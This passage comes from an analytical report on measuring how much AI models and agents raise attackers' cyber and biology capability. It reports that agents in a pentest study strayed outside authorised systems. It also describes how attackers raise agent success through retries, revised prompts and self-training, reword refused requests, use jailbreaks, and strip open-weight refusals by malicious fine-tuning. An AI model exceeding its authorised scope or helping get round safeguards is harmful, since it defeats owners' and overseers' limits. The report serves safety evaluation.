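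Suppose that 10% of novices succeeded with the old model as a chatbot, 30% with the old model as an agent, 25% with the new model as a chatbot and 90% with the new model as an agent. The agent would add 20 points with the old model and 65 with the new one. Most of the jump from 10% to 90% would come from combining the new model with the agent, rather than from either change alone. If the new chatbot scored 85% instead, the agent would add only 5 points with the new model, and RAND's result would mainly reflect better models. The experiment would need many participants, because estimating how much the agent's effect depends on the model takes about four times as many people as estimating an average effect of the same size.

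The university competition comes closest to this design. While the students competed, Tang and colleagues ran agents on the same 17 new challenges, using the three models available to the students through chat. RAND's trial also used one of these models, Opus 4.1. The number of challenges the agents solved depended on both the model and the agent software.

| Agent software | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
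|---|---|---|---|
| A company's private security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The best agent would have placed second among the human teams, running for about four hours and costing less than $100. The choice of software made little difference with the weakest model, but the strongest model solved between 3 and 12 challenges depending on the software. The four-cell experiment would measure this kind of combined effect.

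The comparison with the students is less reliable. Nobody randomly assigned people to chatbots or agents, the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the students' assistant included some tools. Still, Claude Code, running a model used in RAND's chatbot trial, solved nearly half of the challenges. An agent would probably have solved some of RAND's challenges in 2025 too, though perhaps not the hardest.

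Newer tests show how much the model matters when every model runs as an agent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in every completed run without human help, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

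Even a new version of the same model can perform better than the last. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, an earlier range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

### People working with agents

RAND's re-test had no human participants. In a later experiment in China, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Automation*, 2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to expose a system's weaknesses. They paired participants by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other worked without AI. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the target network, and experts scored each security flaw by its severity.

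| | Without AI | With the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of flaws found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, a much clearer result than in RAND's chatbot trial. The two studies used different tasks, participants and models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the agent. Someone working without AI got the highest individual score, 158.

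Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once, and it did not reach the internal network. They argue from this that people and the agent together could get further than either alone. But seven of the 20 people who had the agent also failed to get inside. If the agent alone had the same 65% chance of success as they did, a single run would still fail about one time in three.

Human help also made a difference in the university competition. The best agent had failed five challenges, and it solved two of them when its developers went back and gave it occasional help. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen, on a machine without one. A person redirected it to the program's code, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and suggested a wider search.

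Supervising an agent can be a lot of work. Participants in the Chinese experiment intervened 1,131 times, or once every eight or nine minutes per person. Almost half of these interventions told the agent what to do next, and about a fifth restricted or stopped it. Even so, 15 of the 20 people with the agent strayed outside the systems they had permission to attack, compared with two of those without it. This could be a serious breach for a professional tester, and the extra activity could attract a defender's attention to a criminal.

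Agents may help weaker hackers most, and there was a hint of this in RAND's chatbot results too. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest between 958 human teams and 120 teams of AI agents under human oversight. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' overall, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. Teams chose whether to use agents, so differences in skill or commitment could explain part of the gap.

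### Steps the agent cannot do

The steps an agent doesn't perform limit how far it can raise the success rate of a whole attack. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of completing each of nine steps, and a tenth depends on a person who succeeds 30% of the time. The whole attack then works about 27% of the time, and even a perfect agent could not raise that above 30%.

In the Chinese experiment, the bottleneck was getting into the internal network. Participants who got in found flaws in about eight systems each, whether or not they had AI. Those who did not get in found flaws in fewer than two. Getting in accounted for most of the difference in how far the groups with and without AI spread.

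There is much more data on the same problem in software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Coding activity, measured by the number of saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180% once they also added agents that work on their own. With all three, the number of projects they worked on rose by 50% and software releases by only 30%.

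These figures do not isolate the effect of agents, because the models improved over the same years. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains followed the launches of major models. But both older and newer tools increased releases less than they increased code. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and publish what the AI produces. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero neither can replace the other at all. For a single stage of production in which both inputs have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

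**Y = [½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³]^(−1/3)**

where Y is the output of the stage, A is the AI-assisted work that goes into it and H is human effort. Both inputs start at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity, but any weights give a ceiling.

The 30% figure cannot be used to estimate the effect on cyberattacks, because hacking has different bottlenecks. A criminal can skip much of the careful review that slows down a software release, and can try many targets and keep only those where the agent succeeds.

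However, nobody was trying to detect the intruder or shut it out in RAND's tests. AISI's two earlier ranges were also undefended, and the simulated attacker started with access to the network. Getting in and staying undetected are additional steps, and defenders can use AI too. Sperisen and colleagues therefore call for tests against active defenders, even though these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

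Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing measurement on bottlenecks, where a little uplift could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. In the ten-step example, perfecting the nine steps that the agent already does well would increase successful attacks by about a tenth. Raising the remaining step's success rate from 30% to 60% would double them.

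## What tools, scaffolding and computing budget add, and who can change them

In the university competition, the strongest model's results depended heavily on the agent software around it. Attackers can look for a better set-up than the tester's. Depending on their level of access, they can give the agent more attempts or more time, rewrite its instructions, connect other tools or train the model further.

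### Five things an attacker can vary

Most safety tests fix the set-up in advance. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, instead measured how far an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget, without expert help or a stronger model. They varied five settings:

- Attempts: the attacker restarts the agent on the same task after a failure.
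- Rounds: the attacker allows more cycles of action and result in each attempt.
- Prompts: after a failure, the model reads the record of what went wrong and adds advice to the instructions for the next attempt.
- Workflow: the model rewrites part of its own scaffold, such as the way the agent plans or chooses between possible actions.
- Self-training: the attacker fine-tunes the model on records of its own successes.

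Extra attempts, extra rounds and better prompts use computing power during the attack. Workflow changes and self-training use it beforehand, on practice tasks, and the attacker can then run the improved agent against many targets.

These methods work best when the attacker can tell whether an attempt succeeded. In a CTF, finding the hidden string proves success. Many real intrusions give a similarly clear signal, because the intruder either gains access or does not. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits automatic improvement for this reason, and because a successful attack can pay for a lot of computing.

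### How repeated attempts add up

If an agent has a probability p of success at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

**P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

With a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

Researchers do not know p, so they estimate the result from a batch of test runs. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

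**pass@k = average over all tasks of [1 − C(k₀ − c, k) ÷ C(k₀, k)]**

Here k₀ is the number of times the researchers ran a task, c is the number of runs that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k runs that contain no success. If an agent solved a task in 3 of 12 runs, its pass@1 is 25%. There are 792 ways to choose five of the 12 runs, and 126 of them contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 84%.

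The benefit of more attempts depends on how an agent's successes are spread across tasks, as well as on its average success rate. An agent could average 10% by having a 10% chance on each of ten tasks, or by always solving one task and never solving the other nine. With ten attempts at each task, it would solve about 65% of the tasks on average in the first case, but still only 10% in the second.

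Repetition also requires a task that the attacker can restart. Wei and colleagues call environments that allow this non-stateful. For example, someone analysing a program on their own computer can restore the original copy after every failure. In a stateful environment, past actions have lasting effects. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, or a server may block the address they came from. If a target shuts the intruder out after three failed attempts, a 10% chance of success per attempt gives a 27% chance overall, and less if each failure alerts the defenders. Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt in stateful environments.

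Attackers can reduce the effect of this limit by practising on an imitation of the target, which Wei and colleagues include in their threat model. Attackers who do not care which organisation they break into can also try others. With ten unconnected organisations and a 10% chance of success against each, they again have a 65% chance of breaking into at least one.

### What $36 of computing bought

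Wei and colleagues ran their main comparison with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tasks came from InterCode CTF, which is based on a contest for high-school students. After removing ten broken tasks, they used 54 for practice and 36 for the test. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the agent solved 58% of the test tasks. They then compared what each method could achieve with eight hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 processor. That computing time cost less than $36.

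| Change | What the budget covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | 33 attempts of 20 rounds, or 5 of 50 rounds | Large gain, with diminishing returns |
| More rounds in one attempt | 40 rounds take about 2.5 of the eight hours | No further gain beyond 40 rounds |
| Revised prompts | Up to 15 attempts | Largest gain of the five |
| Self-training | One cycle of practice, training and testing, about 7 hours | Better on new tasks, but less varied solutions after longer training |
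| Revised workflow | About 2 hours per revision | Better overall, with large swings between revisions |

When the agent could start tasks afresh, its success rate rose from 58% of tasks to more than 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The 58% figure allows one attempt per task, while the higher figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The higher figure is therefore the right one for an attacker who can retry freely, but an attacker with a single chance gains less.

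Revised prompts did better than plain repetition, even with fewer than half as many attempts. The agent often got stuck issuing the same command, and more rounds only prolonged the loop. Advice based on the previous failure could lead the agent to try something different on the next attempt. A test that measures only plain repetition can therefore underestimate what an attacker would achieve with the same money.

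Self-training needed surprisingly little data. The agent succeeded 33 times in its first run through the practice tasks, and five training passes over the records of those successes improved its results on tasks it had never seen. After ten passes, its first attempts at the practice tasks were better, but its solutions had become more alike, so further attempts helped less. This training was mild compared with the malicious fine-tuning a well-resourced team could attempt.

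The model dates from 2024 and the tasks were easy, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about current agents. An agent that already solves 90% of a benchmark can raise its score by at most 11%, however much its owner spends. Newer models may gain far more on harder tasks.

### Newer models and larger budgets

Wei and colleagues' agent stopped improving at 40 rounds. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published tests of newer models with up to 1,000 rounds or 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older models gained less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

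A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress between models look about 60% faster. A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models have the most to gain on those tasks.

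Each doubling of the computing budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so later gains take more compute than earlier ones. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern on cyber ranges, with no plateau observed.

An attacker can also divide a token budget into many short attempts. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Twenty-five short attempts would use the same 50 million tokens and, if independent, would have a 72% chance of at least one success. If the target can be reset between attempts, the short attempts would seem the better choice. But they can't solve tasks that need more than 2 million tokens for any chance of success, however many times the attacker tries.

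In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of spending tokens. Splitting the budget across separate attempts helped most on questions that a model answers without tools, and least on tasks such as software engineering, where an agent builds up files and results as it works. They call these tasks stateful, meaning that work persists within an attempt. An agent can still restart such a task, but it loses its progress, which probably explains the smaller benefit.

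On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and little when feedback is weak. This supports Wei and colleagues' argument about hacking and suggests that the gains may be smaller in laboratory biology, where results can take days.

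Even within cybersecurity, attackers may gain more than defenders from a larger computing budget. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents a spending limit for each task. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% of attempts at a set of CTF challenges with a limit of $0.80, and 86% with $2.10. On questions about a simulated break-in, which test a defender's skill at searching records, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues attribute the difference to defenders having to choose the right searches, which extra reasoning does not guarantee.

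### When tools help and when they hurt

A tool that computes an answer should help any model that can operate it. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry and a simulator that could calculate the answers. In one version, the agent received a table of contents for the simulator's output and had to open the relevant part. In the other, it received the output directly, shortened if it was very long.

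| Model | Best score without the simulator | Simulator with table of contents | Simulator with direct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash lost 17 points with the table of contents because it used up its 24 permitted steps looking through the simulator's output and often gave no answer. When it received the output directly, it scored higher than it did without the simulator. Anyone who tested only the table-of-contents version would have concluded that the simulator made this model worse.

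With the simulator, even the strong models missed some questions they had answered correctly without it. Opus 4.6 gained 97 correct answers and lost 14. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues take these losses as a sign that tools introduce their own errors. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, though, since each question had only four options.

Biology tests have a similar problem, because a low score on an agent test may reflect weak programming rather than weak biology. An attacker could fix weak programming with better software or a skilled helper. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, introduced *DISSECT*, a benchmark of nine tasks. These include pairs with the same scientific content in which only one version requires the model to write and run code. Some models scored near the top without code and near the bottom with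 it, and the ranking of the models could change. The evidence comes from only two pairs, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The study also found that some models refused questions when they had tools but answered the same questions without them. An evaluator who counts such refusals as failures will underestimate the model's knowledge. Agents may also leave their tools unused. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on unsolved biomedical questions, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 made no tool calls on more than 60% of the harder questions, and instead declined to answer or relied on memory.

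An agent with one flexible tool can do as well on office tasks as an agent with a terminal, which lets it run almost any command on a computer. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 729 office tasks on three business platforms. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent with a catalogue of ready-made tools completed 33% of the tasks, and an agent with a terminal completed 73%. To test how much of the benefit came from the terminal itself, the researchers built an agent that had no terminal, only a single tool that could send any request to the platform. It completed 74%, at about a quarter of the terminal agent's cost.

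Most of the terminal's advantage therefore came from the freedom to make any request. The catalogues lacked the tools for many tasks, but even on tasks that every agent could in principle complete, the catalogue agent completed 52% and the terminal agent 73%. The catalogue agent's tools often exposed only a few of the fields a task required. A terminal might matter more for larger jobs, because an agent can use it to store results and repeat an action hundreds of times without a new model call each time.

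This matters for safety because a provider might hope to limit an agent by limiting its tools. On 12 tasks, the catalogue agent used one of its tools to create and run a script on the platform, and so reached data that none of its tools exposed. Bechard and colleagues conclude that it is better to restrict the credential, the account through which the agent acts. If that account can only read records, the agent cannot change them, whatever commands it writes. But this protects only systems whose owners issue the credentials, and an intruder may be using a stolen one.

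The framework that connects a model to its tools may matter less than the tools themselves. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* compares agent frameworks on chemistry and materials tasks and attributes most of the variation to how well the tools fit the task. LatchBio's *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks* reports that, with Claude Opus 4.8, an open-source framework called Pi beat Claude Code by 4.6 points on short biology tasks and lost by 4.8 points on long ones. The much wider spread in the university competition may be partly due to differences in the agents' tools.

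### Small models need different fixes

In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested whether simple changes could improve models small enough to run on one machine. They gave 16 open-weight models and GPT-5 30 increasingly difficult, harmless tasks, from following an instruction to planning many steps under lasting constraints. The strongest small model overall, Google's Gemma 4 26B, matched GPT-5 with a 60% pass rate. On the planning tasks, Gemma passed none of its runs and GPT-5 passed 10%.

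The two models failed at planning in different ways, and no single change fixed both problems. Gemma usually ran out of steps or called tools that did not exist, while GPT-5 usually stopped early or wrote a plan without carrying it out.

- An explicit instruction to submit the answer took Ministral 3 8B from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5 on one planning task. The model had been doing the work correctly without submitting it. The instruction did nothing for four other models.
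- Twice as many steps took GPT-5 from 1 of 9 to 4 of 9 on the same task. It made little difference on the others, because GPT-5 stopped well before the limit.
- Turning off step-by-step reasoning on two-tool tasks helped Qwen3 32B by 12 points and hurt the 8B and 14B versions by 9 and 12.
- A prompt that separated planning, action and submission made all four models tested worse, by 5 to 33 points.

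The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only five tasks at each level. Still, an evaluator who tries the same improved set-up on every model could easily miss a change that would help a particular model. After an open release, any user who finds that change can share it.

### Which access levels leave which settings open

The table adds safeguards to the five settings because safeguards can determine the result before the other settings matter. In Kassianik and colleagues' CTF tests, safeguards stopped Claude Fable 5 in all 117 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 106, and a larger budget would not have helped in those runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none, even though the researchers used commercial hosting services instead of running it themselves.

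A "hosted agent" here is a product in which the provider runs both the model and the scaffold. Cells marked E are based on evidence from a study in which people with that level of access changed the setting or were limited by the provider's control of it. Cells marked R are based on reasoning about how such services work.

| Access level | Attempts | Rounds and tokens | Prompts | Tools and workflow | Training | Safeguards |
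|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | User, by hand (R) | User, by hand (E) | User, alongside the provider's own (E) | Mostly provider (R) | Provider (R) | Provider (E) |
| Hosted agent | User, within usage limits (R) | Provider sets the limit (R) | User, alongside the provider's own (R) | Mostly provider (R) | Provider (R) | Provider (R) |
| API | User (E) | User (E) | User (E) | User (E) | Provider (R) | Provider (E) |
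| Fine-tuning API | User (R) | User (R) | User (R) | User (R) | User supplies examples, provider can refuse them (R) | Provider, but training may weaken refusals (R) |
| Vetted tier | User (E) | User (E) | User (R) | User (E) | Provider (R) | Provider, often relaxed (E) |
| Open weights | User (E) | User (E) | User (E) | User (E) | User (E) | User (E) |

The evidence for chat products comes from the RAND trial and the university competition, where people reworded refused requests and carried commands back and forth themselves. For the API row, Kassianik and colleagues ran their own agent with repeated attempts and spending limits, and Karmakar and Chatterjee changed GPT-5's instructions and step limit. For the vetted row, AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview in its own scaffold with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, though a government tester probably gets more freedom than an ordinary vetted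 customer. For open weights, Wei and colleagues varied all five settings, and the evidence for the last column is that Llama's safety training can be removed cheaply.

An ordinary API customer can therefore change four of the five settings, including the prompts that produced the largest gain in Wei and colleagues' tests. Open weights also give the user control over training and safeguards, and nobody can cut the user off for trying too often. This comparison assumes equally capable models. A stronger model behind an API could give more help than a weaker one that the user fully controls, if its safeguards don't block the request.

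The fine-tuning row has the weakest support. Wei and colleagues warn in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that fine-tuning APIs and repeated queries give attackers much more room to improve an agent. But they did their self-training on a downloaded model, where no provider could inspect or reject the training examples.

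## Open weights: estimating the worst case before release

Safety tests of open-weight models usually examine the version the developer publishes, with its refusals in place. Users can train the refusals away, add skills and connect any tool, so these tests give only a lower limit on what people can do with the weights. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights needs an estimate of the upper limit.

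An open-weight model can score much higher after further training than it does as released. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training, it scored above OpenAI's baseline for human experts, which was about 20%. The score rose partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at biology.

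### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI's researchers call this further training malicious fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they describe trying it on gpt-oss-120b before release.

The researchers first removed the model's refusals by continuing its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good outputs, with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general tests. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. An attacker might not need this second step, because a company training the model for legitimate biology or security work could produce the same skills by accident.

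The study assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker can retrain gpt-oss but could not build a model of its quality from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods, so the estimate overstates what almost anyone outside a leading AI company could do. Some of the biology data also took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have.

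METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, notes that the study did not cover actors with more resources, who could do more. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own research and then publish the new weights, which a novice could download without paying for the training. This matters because a model reaches OpenAI's "High" risk threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

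### A browser for biology and a terminal for hacking

The researchers trained one version of the model for each domain.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Web browser | Terminal with security software, and a web browser |
| Training material | Biology questions, laboratory protocols with planted errors, browsing tasks | 264 CTF challenges |
| Tests | Four used by OpenAI and four from SecureBio | Professional-level CTFs and five cyber ranges |
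| Comparison models | OpenAI's o3 with refusals removed; DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | OpenAI's o3 |
| Result against o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on three; about level on SecureBio's | Worse on CTFs; no model completed a range without hints |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored below o3 only on average, since it roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests.

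In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest from human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. The researchers targeted this weakness, as an attacker could, by having o3 insert mistakes into protocols from the internet and training gpt-oss to find them. After this training, the model still fell short of the experts.

The fine-tuned model was generally the best open-weight model in biology, but often only by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. On most of OpenAI's own tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without a browser. The researchers concluded that the release would add little risk.

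Browsing helped in biology but not in cybersecurity. In biology, most of the improvement came from browsing and from removing refusals. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. The researchers had blocked websites that contained solutions. Browsing probably helped more in biology because many biology questions depend on facts scattered across published papers, while a CTF player mostly has to experiment on the target.

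Extra training raised the score on professional CTFs slightly, but chance could explain the gain. Most failures happened because the agent misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools or abandoned promising approaches, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. Other methods, such as choosing the best of several possible actions at each step, added at most four percentage points.

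The researchers also estimated how far an attacker could get by trying again. They adjusted the usual formula for repeated attempts to allow for an agent making the same mistake more than once:

**P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)**

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent. In a hypothetical case where p is 10% and α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones and give a 65% chance of success. For gpt-oss, the researchers estimated that reaching 75% on the professional CTFs would take 367 attempts. An attacker searching source code for flaws on a private computer could make that many, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

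The cybersecurity results are a weak guide to current models. The agent failed mainly at planning and persistence, and newer models are much better at both. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight GLM-5.2, without any malicious fine-tuning, completed about 11 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack.

### How the estimate could be wrong

OpenAI's researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the tools they gave gpt-oss. With the same treatment, DeepSeek or Kimi might have matched gpt-oss. The comparison therefore probably overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, so this gap does not undermine the decision to release it. But the study did not measure the worst case for the models that were already available.

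Other limits make the risk look smaller. The scaffolds were simple, with little more than a browser or terminal. The researchers acknowledge that scaffolds that divide work among several agents or use specialised security software could have raised the scores. The training sets were small, and the cybersecurity set had no real, previously unknown software flaws. An attacker could also train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

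The scaffold problem grows with time because someone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can run the same weights in agent software written a year later. If that software makes the model much more capable, OpenAI can repeat the test but cannot withdraw the weights. An estimate made before release therefore needs a safety margin for tools that do not exist yet. OpenAI's study has no explicit margin for this, although its generous assumptions about the attacker may partly serve as one.

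Outside review improved the study. METR limited its 17 recommendations to changes OpenAI could make in 14 business days, and OpenAI adopted nine. One led the company to rerun a biology test because an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI adopted only two of METR's six suggestions for further evaluations and benchmarks.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but did not share them or explain the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the thresholds. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests, but that group works for the company that wanted to publish the model, so the lack of published criteria matters more.

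### Refusals in chat and in agent tasks

The main public assessments of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, used the model with its refusals intact. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports very different behaviour in two cybersecurity tests.

In the first, CAISI sent the model 30 single requests for help with attacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

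The second test used GLM-5.2 as an agent. In each of ten tasks, it received a version of V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. That version had a known flaw, and GLM-5.2 had up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it could. It refused none of the tasks.

The difference may come from how the requests were framed rather than from the model working as an agent. The chat requests described a harmful purpose, while the exploit tasks did not, and CAISI suggests that GLM-5.2's safeguards depend on such overtly malicious framing. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model the same tasks with and without a stated purpose, both in chat and as an agent. Either explanation points to a weakness in the safeguards, because an attacker can ask an agent for an exploit without saying why they want it.

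GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI could not finish its cybersecurity test. CAISI and SaferAI asked different questions, which may explain why only CAISI saw GLM-5.2 refuse in biology.

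The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but a few more attempts got past the refusals. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that safeguards also failed to stop another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, from attempting offensive tasks in government tests.

All these results come from prompting alone, so CAISI treats its findings as a lower bound on misuse. Removing refusals would change little on the exploit tasks, because GLM-5.2 already attempted all ten. It could matter more in biology, where the model still refused some questions. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with refusals removed or train the model for harmful skills, so its report does not give a worst-case estimate like OpenAI's.

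### Hardware, running costs and skill

The best open-weight models are too large for most individuals' hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts the model at 750 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. In the 8-bit form that CAISI used, each parameter takes one byte, so the weights alone fill about 750 gigabytes. That is more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in eight Nvidia H100 processors, which were enough for an 8-bit Llama 3.1 405B. CAISI used H200s and the newer B200s and B300s.

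Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, is even larger. TrustList's *Ergo* lists downloads from 626 gigabytes in the most compressed form to 2.22 terabytes at full precision. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token. This design greatly reduces the computation per token, but the machine must still keep all the parameters readily accessible because the next token may need different ones.

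Software can be an obstacle too. Ergo is optimised for Amazon's own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch questioning how easy it will be to run elsewhere at first. Amazon says the model works with SGLang and vLLM, two popular programs for running open-weight models. Even government testers ran only some of their usual evaluations on the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 because of the hosting set-up.

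Renting processors is far cheaper than buying them. In Wei and colleagues' study, eight hours on one H100 cost less than $36. The same amount would rent eight H100s for one hour, and running all eight continuously for a month would cost about $26,000. The larger processors that GLM-5.2 needs would cost more. A criminal group could afford this for a valuable target, but most lone novices could not.

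A commercial host spreads the cost of its machines over many customers. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But the host may monitor its customers, and running the model privately avoids that monitoring.

These costs do little to stop users from removing a model's refusals, which takes much less computing than the domain training for which OpenAI had a seven-figure budget. Users can also share the modified models. In a pilot study, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails left on such models.

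### Tamper-resistant training

Developers could avoid much of this problem if safeguards survived changes to the weights. One approach trains the model against simulated attacks so that later attempts to remove its refusals or restore dangerous knowledge fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method of this kind and reported that it withstood demanding tests. However, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which the method held up poorly against further training and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks.

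*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences. It used nine kinds of tampering attack and searched for effective settings for each combination of model and attack. It scored the harmfulness of the tampered models' answers from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were.

An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Without this rule, tampering could produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be useful. Even with the rule, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack, and the defended versions did no better.

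The search for settings matters because developers of defences often test them against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that defences advertised as resisting thousands or tens of thousands of training steps lasted only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. Most of the models in *TamperBench* were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but nothing in the results suggests that refusals in larger models would be safe from tampering.

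### Leaving knowledge out of training

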